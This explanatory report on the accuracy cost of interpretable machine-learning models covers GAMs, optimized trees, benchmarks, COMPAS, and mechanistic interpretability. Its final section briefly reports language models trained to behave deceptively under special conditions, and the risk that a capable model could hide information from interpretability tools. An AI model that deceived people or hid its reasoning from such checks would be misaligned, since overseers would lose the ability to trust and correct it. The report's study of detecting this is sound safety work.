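Here β₀ is a starting value, d is the number of variables, and each f is a curve that the training program fits to the data. Suppose a bike-hire company uses a GAM to predict how many bikes people will rent in a given hour. For a cold, damp morning, someone could look up each contribution on its curve (the numbers are invented):

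| Variable | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | – | 190 |
| Hour | 8 am | +140 |
| Temperature | 5 °C | −70 |
| Humidity | 80% | −20 |
| Prediction | – | 240 |

These numbers are the whole calculation, and the curves show how the prediction would change at another hour or temperature. For a yes-or-no question, the GAM converts the total to a probability using σ, the same function soft decision trees use, so a total of −1 becomes 27%.

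Several benchmarks include two modern kinds of GAM. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) builds each curve from many small decision trees, so the curve can follow sudden jumps. An interpretable generalized additive neural network (IGANN) starts with straight lines and bends them only where the data require it.

A GAM can be inaccurate when the effect of one variable depends on another. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) gives an example from real bike-rental data. In its model, 8 am adds 246 rentals on working days, when people commute, and subtracts 122 on days off. A GAM has only one curve for the hour. If five days in seven are working days, the two effects average to about +141, which is 105 too low on working days and 263 too high on days off. A separate term for working days would not fix this, because it would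 shift every hour by the same amount, and the difference between working days and days off changes with the hour. At 10 am, the effect is −107 on working days and +12 on days off.

The usual remedy is a pairwise GAM, or GA²M, which adds a term f_ij(x_i, x_j) for some pairs of variables. A person can view each of these pairwise terms as a heat map. In the bike example, the pairwise GAM had seven heat maps involving the hour, so anyone who wanted to know how the hour affects rentals had to combine the hour's curve with all seven.

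The same study proposes replacing the heat maps with several curves per variable and a simple condition for choosing among them, such as whether it is a working day. In a test, 25 participants correctly answered 54% of questions about the hour using these curves, and 34% using the pairwise GAM's curve and heat maps. The researchers did not balance the order in which people saw the two formats, so practice may explain part of the difference. Still, the 34% score is a reason for caution about treating pairwise GAMs as interpretable in benchmarks.

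### Optimized trees and the FICO data

Small decision trees handle interactions naturally, because each question depends on the answers before it. An algorithm for optimized sparse trees looks for the tree that minimizes

error rate + λ × number of leaves.

Checking every tree would take far too long, so the algorithm discards whole groups of trees that cannot beat the best one found so far. Suppose λ, the penalty per leaf, is 0.5 percentage points and the best tree so far has an error of 28% and seven leaves, for a total of 31.5. A tree with 63 leaves has a penalty of 31.5 even if it makes no mistakes, so the algorithm can ignore all trees of that size or larger. It can also abandon a half-built tree whose finished leaves already make too many mistakes. Numerical variables first have to be converted into yes-or-no questions, such as "is income below 30,000?", and the result is the best tree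 only for the questions included in the search.

A well-known success for such trees is a dataset from FICO, the major US credit-scoring company, on who will default on a loan. FICO supplied it for a 2018 contest in explaining black boxes. According to Rudin and colleagues, the organizers thought that no model of these data could be both interpretable and accurate. Their 2024 paper gives these test accuracies:

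| Model | Type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Black box | 69.7% |
| Neural network with eight layers | Black box | 72.2% |
| Boosted trees | Black box | 72.3% |
| Support vector machine with curved boundaries | Black box | 72.7% |
| Optimized tree with seven leaves | Interpretable | about 72% |
| GAM with 11 variables | Interpretable | 72.4% |
| Logistic regression | Interpretable | 73.1% |
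| Two-layer additive risk model | Interpretable | 73.8% |

The tree is about 0.7 points less accurate than the best black box, and the additive risk model is about 1.1 points more accurate. Neither difference is reliable, because accuracy typically varied by about 2 points from one test sample to another. The additive model has no interaction terms and the tree relies entirely on interactions, yet they are about equally accurate, as one would expect if the Rashomon set is large.

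The FICO data are another counterexample to the claim that interpretability always reduces accuracy. Logistic regression, which models neither curves nor interactions, did at least as well as every black box. But because extra complexity brought no gain on these data, they cannot show how a small tree or a GAM would do on a task where complexity helps.

Optimizing a tree does not necessarily make it more accurate either. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared optimized trees with ordinary ones on 79 datasets with yes-or-no answers. The optimized trees were much smaller, and so easier to read, but they were slightly less accurate and took about 100 times as long to train. These results don't support Rudin's objection to Breiman's grade for CART, though the benchmark limited the final training to five minutes.

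### Benchmarks with many datasets

The best-known comparison of GAMs with black boxes is *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024), which covers 20 datasets, half with yes-or-no answers and half with numerical ones. It compares seven kinds of GAM with two classical interpretable models (decision trees and linear or logistic regression) and five black boxes (random forests, the boosted-tree methods XGBoost and CatBoost, and two kinds of neural network). Tuning the models took 68,500 runs.

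Kruschel and colleagues conclude that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data. This conclusion does not establish how often interpretable models lose accuracy. Three of the six researchers had helped develop IGANN, one of the GAMs in the comparison.

*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* compared XGBoost with an EBM without pairwise terms on 24 other datasets. XGBoost was more accurate on 12 of the 14 datasets with numerical answers but on only 5 of the 10 with yes-or-no answers, which suggests that how much accuracy an interpretable model loses depends on the type of task. The paper also tested its own model, which has several curves per variable. On the numerical tasks, this model typically closed 17% of the gap between the EBM and XGBoost when each curve could depend on one condition,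 37% with two conditions and 49% with three. It also became harder to read as its accuracy improved, with the typical number of interactions a reader had to follow rising from about 2 to 4.5 and then to 9.6.

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, found a gap on yes-or-no tasks too. They averaged the AUC over eight datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, spam and wine quality. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

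Four black-box methods had an average AUC of 0.917, a GAM 0.900 and a linear model 0.883. Out of 1,000 pairs of one positive and one negative case, the black boxes would put about 83 in the wrong order, the GAM 100 and the linear model 117. Replacing straight lines with curves thus closed half the gap, and Selbæk and Hammer attribute the other half to interactions. Since 0.917 is an average over four methods, the gap to the best black box on each dataset is probably larger.

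Billa and colleagues ran a much bigger study, with 216 datasets and more than 700,000 training runs. They compared only interpretable methods, so their results show how much accuracy varies among those methods but don't measure the accuracy cost of interpretability. On the 137 datasets with numerical answers, EBMs did best, followed by a group that included IGANN and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. Linear models were among the weakest. On the 79 datasets with yes-or-no answers, EBMs had a slight lead and most other methods were hard to tell apart. For numerical predictions, a researcher who tests only linear regression could therefore report a much larger accuracy cost than one who also tries an EBM.

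The largest collection, the TALENT benchmark, has 300 datasets. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) used it to compare their own pairwise GAM with about 30 other models. The GAM ranked 7th of 32 on classification and 11th of 29 on numerical predictions. They did not tune its settings for each dataset, so it might do better with tuning.

This is a good result for a model without deep layers, but weaker evidence for readable models. The GAM uses every pair of variables, so a table with 20 variables needs 190 heat maps, and versions without pairs did worse in the researchers' trials. Ranks also don't show how far apart the models are, so the model in 7th place could be 0.1 or 5 points behind the leader.

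### Predictions outside the training data

Dimitriadis and colleagues also tested models on cases unlike those in the training data, whereas most benchmarks draw training and test cases from the same source. For each dataset, a search program looked for a region of the data that a standard model predicted poorly when trained on the rest. The researchers removed that region, trained their GAM and LightGBM (another kind of boosted trees) on the remaining cases, and tested both models on the region. They measured the results with R², the share of the variation in the answers that a model explains. An R² of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always predicting the average, and a negative value is worse than that.

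Across 22 datasets, the GAM's R² fell by 0.25 less than LightGBM's on average, but two datasets accounted for about 60% of the total difference. On one of them, a set of laptop prices, LightGBM's R² fell by 2.7. The median difference was only 0.12, and on four datasets the GAM's R² fell further than LightGBM's. The GAM's advantage was therefore fairly consistent but usually much smaller than the average. A likely reason is that the GAM's smooth curves continue across a gap in the data, while boosted trees predict constant levels there. A smaller fall does not guarantee a higher final R², because the GAM may have started from a lower one.

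When Billa and colleagues tested models on a range of target values missing from the training data, EBMs, IGANN and symbolic regression stayed at the top of the rankings, but decision trees fell. By contrast, *NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) reports that rule sets trained to imitate a small neural network sometimes outperformed the network on patients with extreme measurements.

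### Which datasets show a gap

Interactions are the clearest warning sign. Take two independent variables that each average zero, and suppose the answer is their product, x₁x₂. For any fixed value of x₁, the average answer is

x₁ × (average of x₂) = x₁ × 0 = 0.

The GAM's curves for x₁ and x₂ are therefore flat, so it predicts zero for every case. A pairwise GAM can fit the product exactly.

Artificial tests in *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* show how much interactions between variables can reduce a GAM's accuracy. When two variables interacted, a plain GAM had an R² of 0.53 and a pairwise GAM 0.97. When the effect of one variable depended on two others, the pairwise GAM reached only 0.71. Interactions raise the lowest error a GAM can achieve, so more data cannot remove that part of the accuracy gap.

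By contrast, Billa and colleagues found that interpretable methods perform about equally well when one variable is closely related to a numerical answer. They could predict fairly well how hard a numerical task would be from this and other properties, such as how close the data are to a straight-line relationship. They had much less success with yes-or-no tasks, where no property reliably predicted which method would perform best. For such a task, there is little alternative to training several models and comparing them.

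Good variables often reduce what a model has to learn. The FICO data include an outside estimate of the borrower's risk and the share of available credit in use, which already combines a debt with a limit. In digit images, by contrast, nearly all the information is in combinations of pixels, and a pairwise GAM over 784 pixels would have 306,936 pairs to choose from. This difference helps explain why a single tree fell much further behind XGBoost on digits than on Lin and Fukuyama's patient data.

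The FICO results also fit the theory that label noise shrinks measured gaps. Even the best models got more than a quarter of the cases wrong, which suggests enough noise to hide a small gap. Billa and colleagues found that nearly all their methods tended to do worse, and to a similar degree, when a rough measure of noise was higher. However, they did not test whether noise narrows the gap between interpretable models and black boxes.

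There is less evidence on dataset size. Theory predicts that larger datasets favour black boxes. Similarly, among the interpretable methods, symbolic regression did worse relative to the others on larger datasets. Its formulas stayed very short even when there was enough data to support longer ones.

It is less clear why gaps are more common for numerical answers than for yes-or-no ones. One possible reason is that many errors in a predicted probability don't affect accuracy. A model that predicts 70% instead of 90% still answers "yes", whereas every deviation adds to the error in a numerical task. But Billa and colleagues also scored the probabilities and still found no clear ranking of methods on yes-or-no tasks, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

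### Foundation models for tables

Many of these comparisons use boosted trees as the black-box baseline, but newer models are often more accurate. One of these, TabPFN, is a tabular foundation model, a transformer pretrained on artificial tables. For a new task, it takes the training rows as part of its input and predicts the missing target values without further training.

Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, compared six models on small regression datasets, all with fewer than 2,000 rows and ten variables. By R², TabPFN had an average rank of 1.63, an EBM with four interaction terms 2.37 and XGBoost 3.30. On such data, the interpretable EBM is therefore usually less accurate than TabPFN, although the ranks do not show by how much. The results also suggest that choosing the EBM over XGBoost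 usually involves no loss of accuracy.

This weakens the theoretical case for simple models on small datasets, because TabPFN's earlier training on other tables probably reduces estimation error without restricting the model to a readable form.

Foundation models also do well on larger tables. *When trees still beat tabular foundation models* describes a benchmark of 189 classification tasks with up to 150,000 rows, on which foundation models had a win rate of about 83% against boosted trees and tuned neural networks. This shows that black boxes have improved, but the benchmark has no category for interpretable models, so it doesn't measure how far ahead of GAMs black boxes are.

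The same progress can help interpretable models. Jia and colleagues used an explanation method to find which combinations of variables most often influenced TabPFN's predictions, and added them to an EBM. These combinations generally improved the EBM more than the pairs chosen by its standard selection method. The final model contains no part of TabPFN, so a person can still read it, although some of the combinations involve three variables and are harder to display than a pair. Foundation models have therefore raised the accuracy of both interpretable and black-box models, and it is unclear from these studies whether the gap between them has grown in percentage points.

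### Datasets, tuning and averages

The choice of datasets can make the accuracy gap look larger or smaller. Selbæk and Hammer left out tables made up mostly of yes-or-no variables, because a curve fits such a variable no better than a straight line does. That removed a dataset on credit, a field where Rudin expects little or no gap. Billa and colleagues left out tasks with more than two classes, so their results do not cover problems like digit recognition. Comparisons on fixed public datasets also miss any gains from correcting the data.

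Tuning can reverse the ranking of two models. The study that introduced IGANN found that it could outperform EBMs without pairwise terms. Billa and colleagues allowed these terms and found that EBMs were often stronger. The comparison on 24 datasets used fixed settings for every model, including XGBoost, so a carefully tuned XGBoost might have had a larger lead over the GAMs. It also counted a difference as a draw if it was no larger than the variation between test samples, which may hide some real losses.

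An average can hide a large loss on a few datasets. If a GAM matches the black box on nine datasets and is 10 percentage points less accurate on the tenth, its average loss is 1 point. A hospital that used the GAM on records like those in the tenth dataset would get 100 more wrong predictions in every 1,000 cases than with the black box.

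## What the results mean for systems where errors are dangerous

A prototype network misread only one or two more MNIST digits than a comparable CNN. A reader might infer that hospitals, courts and developers of advanced AI can use transparent models without losing anything. That inference needs three premises:

- Transparent models will match black boxes in accuracy on the dangerous task too.
- People will understand the models there as well as they do on digits.
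- Understanding the models will make the whole system safer.

A single decision tree misreads far more digits than a CNN. To conclude from this that transparent models would lead to more deaths in a hospital, one must assume that the accuracy loss carries over to medical tasks and that a less accurate model always makes a system less safe.

### Accuracy away from the benchmark

The accuracy lost to interpretability on one dataset doesn't reliably predict the loss on another. Using prototypes lowered accuracy by 0.02 points on digits but by 2.1 points on bird photographs. Breiman's single tree lost 13 points on ZIP code digits but only about 1 point on diabetes data. A hospital that wants to know how much accuracy it would lose has to measure the loss on its own patients' records.

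Accuracy also counts every mistake equally. That is reasonable for reading digits, where mistaking a 4 for a 9 is about as bad as the reverse, but not for diagnosing disease. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients are ill. A model that calls everyone healthy makes 50 mistakes. A model that misses 10 of the ill patients and raises 40 false alarms also makes 50 mistakes, but it is far more useful because it finds the other 40. Two medical models with equal accuracy may therefore differ in safety.

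Labels can also be a problem. Apart from a few errors, an MNIST label is exactly what people want to know about the image, but in many institutions the label is only a stand-in for what matters. Fazelpour gives the example of using a patient's past health spending to measure medical need. Spending was an especially poor guide to the needs of Black patients, so even a perfect prediction of it would have directed help to the wrong people. Comparing test accuracy would not reveal this fault, whether or not the model was a black box.

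Conditions also change after testing. Rudin describes a neural network for X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared in some images and indicated the type of equipment. Such a network can do well on test images from the same hospitals but much worse after a hospital buys new machines.

### Understanding away from the benchmark

Almost anyone can judge whether a prototype looks like a 4, but judging a prototype of a breast lesion takes a radiologist. Some models that are readable on digits also stop being readable on harder data. Elazar's small mixtures of experts matched black boxes on MNIST but not on colour photographs, where higher accuracy would probably require more experts than a person could inspect.

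Results on handwritten digits can also make transparency look harder to achieve than it is in areas such as lending. Lenders already understand variables such as income and existing debt, whereas a single pixel means little on its own.

The word "interpretable" can mean different things in benchmark studies and in medicine. In *Shaking up the dogma*, Grote and Buchholz discuss a prototype network for breast lesions in mammograms whose accuracy came close to the best available. They write that calling this network interpretable involves a "subtle semantic shift". It counts as interpretable because its developers built in medical knowledge and made it compare images in a way that resembles a physician's reasoning, although it is neither simple nor linear. Its result is therefore evidence only about partly readable networks.

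### Rudin's proposals

Rudin advises people who make high-stakes decisions to use interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. Building such a model can take much more work, but Rudin argues that an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model.

The main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. An algorithm that searches for the best short list of rules produced this alternative, which a court would apply from top to bottom:

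1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. If the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. If the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The rules and COMPAS had similar rates of correct predictions and false alarms on data from Broward County, Florida. Comparing these two rates is better than comparing overall accuracy, because wrongly detaining someone and wrongly releasing someone do different kinds of harm.

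COMPAS is a black box because it is secret, not because it is too complicated, so it is weaker evidence about the accuracy cost of interpretability than it seems. According to Rudin, experts designed it without a standard machine-learning algorithm, and its documentation suggests that people could follow it if the company published it. Rudin also cites more relevant studies, in which interpretable and standard machine-learning methods predicted reoffending about equally well.

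The short rules have two practical advantages. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, the chance of at least one error in a form with 130 entries is

1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 73%,

compared with about 3% for a form with three entries. A test on carefully checked data would miss this source of mistakes. The rules also make it obvious what they leave out. COMPAS does not take the seriousness of the current crime into account, and judges are supposed to allow for it themselves, but Rudin suspects that many do not know this.

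Rudin proposes two possible laws. The stricter would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Rudin acknowledges that a ban that is too broad could discourage companies from developing useful systems. Companies that charge for each prediction would have little to sell if the model fitted on a card, so Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum and publishing the model.

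A ban would force regulators to decide what counts as equal performance. On the FICO loan data, accuracy varied by about 2 points from one test sample to another, so a company could present a 1-point gap as either a real advantage or noise. The reporting rule fits the evidence better, because the accuracy lost by using an interpretable model varies so much between tasks and can usually be measured. But under this rule, a company could train the interpretable model carelessly to make its black box look necessary. Rudin expects the risk of public criticism to discourage this, but that would work only if outsiders could see the data and repeat the comparison.

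### Lives saved by a more accurate model

Fazelpour reports that the philosopher Alex John London considers accuracy and reliability more important in health care than being able to explain a decision. Doctors can pursue safety in other ways, such as checking that a model stays accurate for different groups of patients.

Suppose 1,000 people in a screening programme have cancer. If a black box detects 92% of cases and an interpretable model detects 90%, choosing the interpretable model means missing 20 more cancers. Anyone who prefers it has to name a benefit that at least makes up for those missed cases.

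Fazelpour replies that most such models advise people instead of deciding alone, so what matters is the accuracy of the person and the model together. Research on human teams has found that the best group does not always consist of the best individuals, because members with different strengths can correct each other. Suppose a model is right with probability a, a doctor corrects a share c of its mistakes, and the doctor wrongly overrules a share w of its right answers. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, their joint accuracy is

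a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c.

If a doctor using an interpretable model with 90% accuracy corrects 30% of its mistakes and wrongly overrules 0.5% of its right answers, their joint accuracy is 92.6%. That is better than a black box with 92% accuracy whose advice the doctor always follows. But if the doctor wrongly overrules 2% of the interpretable model's right answers, joint accuracy falls to 91.2% and the black box does better. Because an accurate model is usually right, overruling even a small share of its right answers can cancel the benefit of correcting its mistakes.

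Updates are another reason to look beyond test accuracy. A new version of a model may be more accurate overall but make mistakes on cases where doctors had learned to trust the old one. Fazelpour notes that developers can limit such surprises by keeping the new version consistent with what users expect. This may lower the model's test accuracy but improve the decisions people make with it.

A less accurate model does not always lead to worse decisions, so the digit results do not show that interpretable models are a bad choice where errors are dangerous. Whether doctors gain enough from an interpretable model to make up for its lower test accuracy is an empirical question.

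### A matter of fact or of values

Many philosophers of machine learning argue that choosing between accuracy and interpretability requires a value judgement. A less accurate model may delay diagnoses, and a less interpretable one may prevent human oversight, so someone has to decide which risk is worse.

Grote and Buchholz argue that facts about the task can often settle it. They say that a trade-off exists only if two conditions hold: people cannot have both properties at once, and the choice between them is hard because each option is better in some respect. They describe ways to remove one of these conditions:

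- If the data consist of meaningful variables, an interpretable model may be as accurate as a black box, which leaves nothing to trade. They accept Rudin's argument for such data, but note that machine learning is often most useful on other kinds.
- If one property clearly matters more for the purpose, the choice is not hard. Their example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structures of proteins. Biologists can check its predictions by experiment, so it makes sense to choose the most accurate version.
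- A trade-off may disappear with time, if researchers learn which parts of a black box matter and distil them into a simpler model. Grote and Buchholz acknowledge that nobody has done this for AlphaFold.

They also say that they know of no proof that the trade-off exists. By contrast, there is a theorem that no model can generally satisfy certain statistical definitions of fairness all at once. A general proof of the trade-off would need an agreed definition of interpretability. With a fixed definition, a proof for a particular task can be easy. If only linear classifiers count as interpretable, for example, no interpretable model can perfectly predict whether the lamp with two switches is on.

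Their argument works best where people agree on the purpose. In a hospital or a court they may not, and the choice depends partly on values. Fazelpour cites Babic and colleagues, who hold that accuracy should come first in diagnosis, but that a hospital may give up some accuracy for interpretability when it decides who gets scarce resources, because it owes patients a fair procedure. Better measurements could show how much accuracy the hospital would lose, but people would still have to judge whether a fair procedure is worth that loss.

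Fazelpour adds that even people who agree on their values cannot choose the right model from a chart of accuracy against interpretability alone, because a simple model might not produce the trust they want from it. In one study Fazelpour cites, people lost trust in predictions when they saw that a simple decision tree had made them.

### How much accuracy people would give up

Rafique, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency Promotion with Model-Agnostic Linear Competitors*, asked people how much accuracy they would sacrifice to use an interpretable model instead of a black box. They recruited 71 people (72 by the count in their introduction), mainly graduate students and online workers, and taught them how to read a linear model. The answers come from the 61 participants who then passed a test question.

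The largest group would accept an accuracy loss of at most 5%. The paper's introduction makes the slightly stronger claim that most users would tolerate no more than that. A few people would accept no loss at all, and a few others would accept any loss. On three of the four datasets that Rafique and colleagues tested, ordinary interpretable models lost about 10%, more than most of these people would have accepted.

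The figure is a poor guide to systems where errors are dangerous, because the survey was about predicting which customers a company would keep. The same loss of accuracy also increases mistakes by different proportions on different tasks. Losing 5 percentage points would mean more than 14 times as many mistakes for a digit model as accurate as VGG-11, but only about a fifth more for a loan model that is already wrong in 27% of cases.

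Rafique and colleagues also proposed a hybrid that uses linear models for easy cases and a black box for the rest. Each class has its own linear model, which scores every case. If one score is higher than all the others by a large enough margin, the hybrid picks that class. Otherwise, it sends the case to the black box. On data from a survey of children's health in India, the linear models handled 77.7% of cases, and the hybrid was 66.4% accurate, compared with 66.0% for the black box alone.

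Many participants liked the hybrid, especially when its accuracy improved. But it leaves the hard cases to the black box, and when errors are dangerous, those may be the cases where a doctor most wants to understand the answer.

### Finding faults and resisting attacks

The best evidence that interpretability improves safety comes from developers who use it to find faults before a model goes into service. In Rudin's power-grid project, reading the models exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data had been produced. Pearce and colleagues examined the weights of a bilinear network trained on digits and found that it relied on pixels near the edge of the image. In both cases, experts had time to study the whole model.

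The X-ray network is weaker evidence, because researchers discovered its use of the word "portable" even though it was a black box. Rudin argues that an interpretable model would have revealed this use, but the example shows only that such faults occur. It doesn't show that a transparent model is needed to expose them.

Interpretability may also make models more resistant to deliberate attack. Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2025) tested this in *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* with networks that rate the emotions in film music, such as tension and tenderness. Their interpretable network, a concept bottleneck, first rated each piece on seven musical features, including dissonance and melodiousness, and then computed each emotion as a weighted sum of these ratings.

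The attack starts with the network's input, a picture of the sound's frequencies over time. At each step, a program calculates whether raising or lowering each value would increase the network's error, then changes the value slightly in that direction. It repeats this up to 1,000 times, keeping the total change to each value within a small limit.

Hoedt and colleagues compared the interpretable network with two black boxes, one of which had the same structure but no named features. They also tried adversarial training on both black boxes, adding attacked examples to the training data. The table gives the average correlation between the networks' and people's ratings of unaltered music, where 1 is a perfect linear match.

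| Network | Correlation on unaltered music | Damage from the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary black box | 0.73 | Large |
| Black box with the interpretable network's structure | 0.70 | Large |
| Ordinary black box, adversarial training | 0.67 | Small |
| Black box with the same structure, adversarial training | 0.66 | Small |
| Interpretable network | 0.67 | Small |

The interpretable network was less accurate than the ordinary black box, but about as accurate as the black boxes that resisted the attack. In this experiment, someone who needed a robust model anyway would have lost no further accuracy by choosing the interpretable one. The interpretable network also took less computation than adversarial training.

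Interpretability may not have caused the robustness. The interpretable network learned its musical features from 5,000 clips that musicians had rated, while the black boxes learned only from 360 film-music excerpts, so the additional data may have helped. Hoedt and colleagues also caution that they tested only one interpretable model on one task.

### Catching single mistakes

There is less evidence that people who use an interpretable model will notice when it is wrong. Grote and Buchholz describe experiments in which some participants got a simple model and others a black box. In one by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people could follow the simple model's predictions better, but they did not make better decisions and failed to correct its mistakes. Kaur and colleagues found that people could even become overconfident in an interpretable model when its output was obviously wrong. Wan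 and colleagues got a similar result with photographs, where people given a tree's explanations spotted its mistakes only slightly more often than they would have by guessing.

Grote and Buchholz warn against applying these results directly to hospitals. The participants were usually students or online workers, who had little at stake and had never used the model before. A radiologist who works with the same system for a year might learn when to doubt it. This is only a possibility, though, and anyone who justifies a less accurate model by saying that users will catch its mistakes should test whether they do.

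### A costly safety measure

For advanced AI, the main worry is that developers will not adopt a safety measure that makes their systems much weaker or more expensive. People in AI safety call this drawback an alignment tax. A company that accepts it may lose customers to one that doesn't, so a method can work well in research and still have little effect on the systems that people use.

The digit results do little to ease this worry. A prototype network for digits is almost as accurate as an ordinary network, but weight-sparse transformers need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary transformers of similar ability.

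Some developers say that interpretability need not reduce accuracy. Guide Labs' *Interpretable Intelligence* presents Steerling-8B, which the company describes as the first large-scale language model designed to be interpretable, and claims the model shows that capability and understanding "are not at odds". A working model shows that the design is possible, but to show that the design does not reduce capability, the company would have to compare the model with the best ordinary model trained on the same data with the same amount of computation.

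Guide Labs also explains why high accuracy is not enough. A language model trained on Manhattan taxi rides gave almost perfect directions, but its internal map contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other roads. Someone who checked only the directions would have had little reason to suspect this.

### Guessing the right concepts

Some researchers doubt that training models to be interpretable can work. They argue that the designer has to guess in advance what form the model's knowledge should take, such as a tree or a small number of active units. If the guess is wrong, the model performs badly or its parts make no sense, and the failure gives little information about what to change.

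One of the researchers who built the weight-sparse transformers replies that a guess can be useful even if it is partly wrong. Encouraging few units to be active at once produced units that were easier to understand than ordinary neurons, and then restricting the connections between them made circuits much simpler. On this view, researchers can add one constraint at a time and check whether the model becomes easier to understand. The same researcher thinks an interpretable model would be valuable for studying how such systems work even if it were 100 times less efficient than the leading models.

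One researcher's experience with a language model for DNA supports both sides. After months of adjustments, many of the model's neurons matched recognizable biological patterns, without an extra penalty in training. But for two well-known patterns, each 22 DNA letters long, the researcher expected one neuron per pattern and instead found groups of neurons, with each neuron responding to a single position.

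*Insofar as you've missed reality's ontology*, a comment in the same debate, argues that a constraint reduces performance only if it keeps the network from finding the concepts that suit the task. The right constraint might even improve performance by giving the network less to search through. People can guess fairly well which concepts suit digit recognition, since they know that loops and strokes matter. Nobody has a comparable list for everything a large language model has learned, so success with digits is weak evidence that the same approach would reduce accuracy only slightly in such a model.

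### A secret rule for digits

The alternative is to train an ordinary network and then work out what happens inside it, which researchers call mechanistic interpretability. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that years of this work have failed to provide insight into AI behaviour because the approach rests on a flawed assumption. They note that Google DeepMind announced in March 2025 that it was giving the work a lower priority. A month later, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for more of it and predicted an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.

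Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, had earlier created, as a test for the field, the MNIST puzzle that Pearce and colleagues later tried with a bilinear network. Casper was concerned that researchers often chose networks and tasks on which their methods were likely to succeed. Casper therefore divided the digit images into two classes by a secret rule, trained a small CNN on the resulting labels, and challenged others to recover the rule by examining the network. The CNN classified 95.58% of the test images correctly. Casper supplied a few hints, including a picture of a 1.

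Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved it and described their method in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*:

1. They recorded the activity of the 200 neurons in a late layer for each image and compressed it into two numbers, so that they could plot every image as a point. The points formed a V. Images in class 0 lay near its corner and those in class 1 along its arms.
2. They generated the image that most strongly activated each neuron. Many of these images looked like a 1, and many others like the negative of a 1.
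3. They ran the picture from the hint and its negative through the network. One landed at the far end of one arm, and the other matched the direction of the second arm.
4. By trial and error, they found a formula that separated the classes. It multiplies each pixel x of an image by c − ½, where c is the matching pixel in the hint, and adds up the results. Images with a high or low total belong to class 1, and those in between belong to class 0.

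The formula gave the same answer as the network on 96.2% of images. Casper's actual rule added up the absolute differences between an image and the hint, and put images with a small or large total in class 1. The two rules are closely related. If every pixel x is either 0 or 1, and c lies between 0 and 1, then

Σ|x − c| = Σc − 2Σx(c − ½).

The first term on the right is the same for every image, so the two rules rank purely black and white images in the same order, but reversed. Any other difference between the rankings arises because some MNIST pixels are grey.

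Heimersheim and Hobbhahn also tested their account of the network, in which 48 neurons detect the 1, 31 detect its negative, and 121 do nothing useful. They replaced each neuron's activity with its activity on another image, chosen so that the swap should make no difference if their account was right. The network still gave the same answer for 93% to 94% of images. This is much stronger evidence than a picture of a neuron that looks like a 1, because the swaps would probably have changed many more answers if the account were wrong.

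In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper called this a clear win for the field but regretted giving the picture as a hint, because it had let someone else find the rule by trying out the network without looking inside. Casper was confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without the hint.

In a second challenge, Casper trained a small transformer to label pairs of whole numbers by a more complicated rule. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explained much of how the network worked but did not recover the rule. They argued that recovering it was not feasible because the network seemed to label each pair by its similarity to nearby training examples instead of following a program. Casper accepted their solution with reservations and concluded that if large networks mostly work like this, even an excellent account of their mechanisms may not yield a short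 rule that people can use.

Casper described both challenges as "completely toy" and wanted future ones to use realistic problems. A commenter objected that toy problems need few resources, are open to more people and help isolate one difficulty at a time, and that researchers can discard the methods that do not scale. Casper replied that toy problems, hand-picked tasks and a lack of scaling had helped make the field unproductive. The two views are compatible if researchers use toy problems as a first filter. A method that cannot recover a one-sentence rule from a small digit network is unlikely to find a hidden goal in a large language model, but success on the digit network does not show that a method will work on the larger model.

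### One layer of protection

Later work has found some uses for these methods in language models. In their review of the field, Barez and colleagues describe models that researchers had trained to behave deceptively in special circumstances. Standard tests of the models' outputs did not reveal this behaviour, but other researchers could detect it from the models' internal activity. This is a counterexample to the claim that such methods give no insight, although the researchers knew what they were looking for.

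In their review, Barez and colleagues worry most about false confidence. A team might examine 30% of a model's computations, find no sign of deception and call the model safe, even though the deceptive part was in the other 70%. They therefore recommend that researchers state how much of a model they examined and with which tools. For example, researchers should report that they found no deceptive circuit among the top 10% of connections by influence, rather than claim that none exists.

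Even careful explanations can be incomplete. One team explained how small networks had learned a type of abstract arithmetic, a second argued that the explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and a third found that both were incomplete. Replacement models, such as transcoders, can also imitate a network's outputs while working differently, so finding nothing dangerous in the replacement does not show that the original is safe.

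The methods also require more computation as models grow. Training one kind of replacement for a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of hours of graphics-card time, and the leading models are much larger. Methods that need less computation give only a coarse picture. Tools that work in the laboratory can fail without warning on unfamiliar inputs, and a sufficiently capable model might learn to hide information from them. When researchers had AI agents investigate other models, current tools for looking inside those models brought no clear improvement over studying their behaviour.

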